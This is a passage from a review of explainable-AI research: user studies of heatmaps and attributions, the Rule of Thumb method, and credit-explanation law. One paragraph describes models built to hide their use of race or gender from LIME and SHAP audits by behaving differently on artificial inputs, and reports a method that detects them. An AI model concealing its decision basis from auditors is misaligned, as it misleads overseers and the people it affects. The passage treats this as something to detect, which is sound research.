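A heatmap could still help someone decide whether to accept a model's label. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this with 320 members of the public in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Participants saw a photograph, a network's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, while others saw the three most similar training images with that label. Another group saw a map of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier.

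Extremal Perturbation is close to a threshold explanation, except that it fixes the size of the region and looks for the highest score. The researchers combined regions of four sizes into one map.

| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
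| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These averages include images altered to fool the network. None of the heatmaps improved accuracy much, and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. The map that didn't depend on the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM, so any help people got from the heatmaps probably had little to do with how the network had decided.

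Results were better on ordinary ImageNet photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs. There, the network with a confidence cut-off was right 80.8% of the time, people who saw only its confidence reached 84.8%, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%. Nguyen and colleagues also found almost no link between people's accuracy and how well a heatmap matched the object's outline, a common automatic test. They had dropped SHAP after a pilot because its maps were too noisy to use.

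Schuessler and Weiß (2019), in *Minimalistic Explanations*, tested whether people can recognize an object from the decisive region alone. They cut these regions, some chosen by LIME and others by volunteers, out of photographs of seven everyday objects and asked 20 researchers to name the objects. The 15 who returned the questionnaire named 75.6% of the objects when the region explained a correct label, but only 18.5% when it explained a wrong one.

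A small region can be enough for a person to recognise a familiar object, at least when the region consists of whole patches of that object. People did far worse with the scattered 5% of pixels that were enough for the CIFAR-10 networks. If a person recognises a bottle opener from its handle, the explanation is plausible, but the network may not have used the handle in the same way. LIME's supporting patches also may not be sufficient for the network. Some volunteers said that the arrangement of several parts had mattered to them, which a cut-out region can't show.

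### Liking an explanation is not the same as understanding the model

In the Anchors study, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The two who expected to do better with LIME were more precise with anchors. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted accuracy. On film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with anything from 2.9 points less accuracy to 5.2 points more, so a modest link is still possible. In a pilot study for the 2020 paper *LIMEtree*, every participant found LIME easy or very easy to use, but they performed worse with it than with a small decision tree.

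Baer and colleagues, however, found that ratings did correlate with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, but not when they were partly wrong. Users of real systems rarely know whether the heatmap they are looking at is fully correct.

Presentation can matter more than the method. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method that resets one feature at a time, using both to explain a tool that predicts cancer risk. Members of the public and medical students felt they understood the simpler method better and trusted it more. That advantage was no longer clear when both methods were shown as charts, and only the written version of the simpler method did better than the SHAP charts.

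People may also not read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Most participants also saw an attribution. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those tested missed it. This figure somewhat overstates how often people ignore explanations, because the AI had just agreed with each participant's own choice on the easiest question, so they had little reason to read on. Across the 283 people analysed, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's help, close to the AI's own 73%.

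### Rule of Thumb explanations

If the aim is to help people predict a model, one option is to build the explanation for that purpose. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, give each feature value a signed number for how much someone should revise their prediction of the output on learning it. For any set J of known features, the estimate is

output ≈ G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ), summed over the features in J

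where G is the best guess when nothing is known. For a yes-or-no decision, a further function turns the sum into a probability. The method fits one such formula to a whole dataset of recorded decisions, hiding random features during training so that the estimates work as well as possible with partial information.

In the lender's population where income and long employment always go together, the average score is 4.8. Learning either fact should raise the estimate by 2.5 points, and learning both should also raise it by 2.5. Adding one fixed number for each feature can't produce all three results. If training hides each feature half the time, the best compromise is 1.67 for each, with 0.5 for savings and 0.2 for no defaults. The total with everything known is then 8.83 instead of 8, whereas Shapley values would give the correct total. If the lender stopped giving points for employment, income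 and employment would get 1 each, although only income would affect the score.

Rule of Thumb's output looks like a feature attribution, but its aim is closer to that of a probabilistic sufficient set. Both depend on how well a set of known features predicts the decision, but Rule of Thumb optimises the average over all such sets and guarantees nothing about any particular one.

If all inputs are equally likely and the fit minimises squared error, each present feature gets an attribution of 1/4 in both the OR and AND classifiers. The starting guess is 3/4 for OR and 1/4 for AND, so knowing that one feature is present raises the estimate to 1 for OR and to 1/2 for AND. Both estimates are right. The attributions alone don't distinguish the two classifiers, but a reader who also has the starting guess can tell that one feature is enough for OR.

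Rule of Thumb needs only recorded decisions, so it works when nobody can query the model. It is also fast. For a language model that predicts the outcome of Indian court appeals, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one under 0.1 milliseconds, while SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. Rawal and colleagues also tested models built to hide their use of race or gender from LIME and SHAP by behaving differently on artificial inputs, which Rule of Thumb never uses. Rule of Thumb ranked the hidden feature first in at least 89% of explanations in all ten experiments, while LIME and SHAP ranked it first in more than 5% only once.

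The same design means that it can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that only occurs alongside it. In another test, the researchers altered diabetes data so that age had no correlation with the disease, and faulted SHAP and LIME for still giving age some importance. Giving age importance is a mistake if the goal is to learn about diabetes, but it could be right if the goal is to describe the model, which may still have used age.

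### Two legal duties

In the United States, Regulation B entitles a refused credit applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Its official commentary accepts several ways of choosing them, including listing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant. This method is a feature attribution with the average as its reference. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that people can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that disclosing only the algorithm is not enough. It suggested that explaining how far different data would have led to a different result could be sufficient, which is closest to a contrastive set or a counterfactual. This kind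 of explanation and the below-average method can pick out different features. Suppose an applicant has only savings and scores 1, in the population where 90% have no defaults and half have a steady income. The applicant falls 1.8 points below average on defaults and 1.5 on income, so the below-average method would list defaults first. But having no defaults would raise the score only to 3, which is still a refusal, while a steady income would raise it to 4, enough to get the loan.
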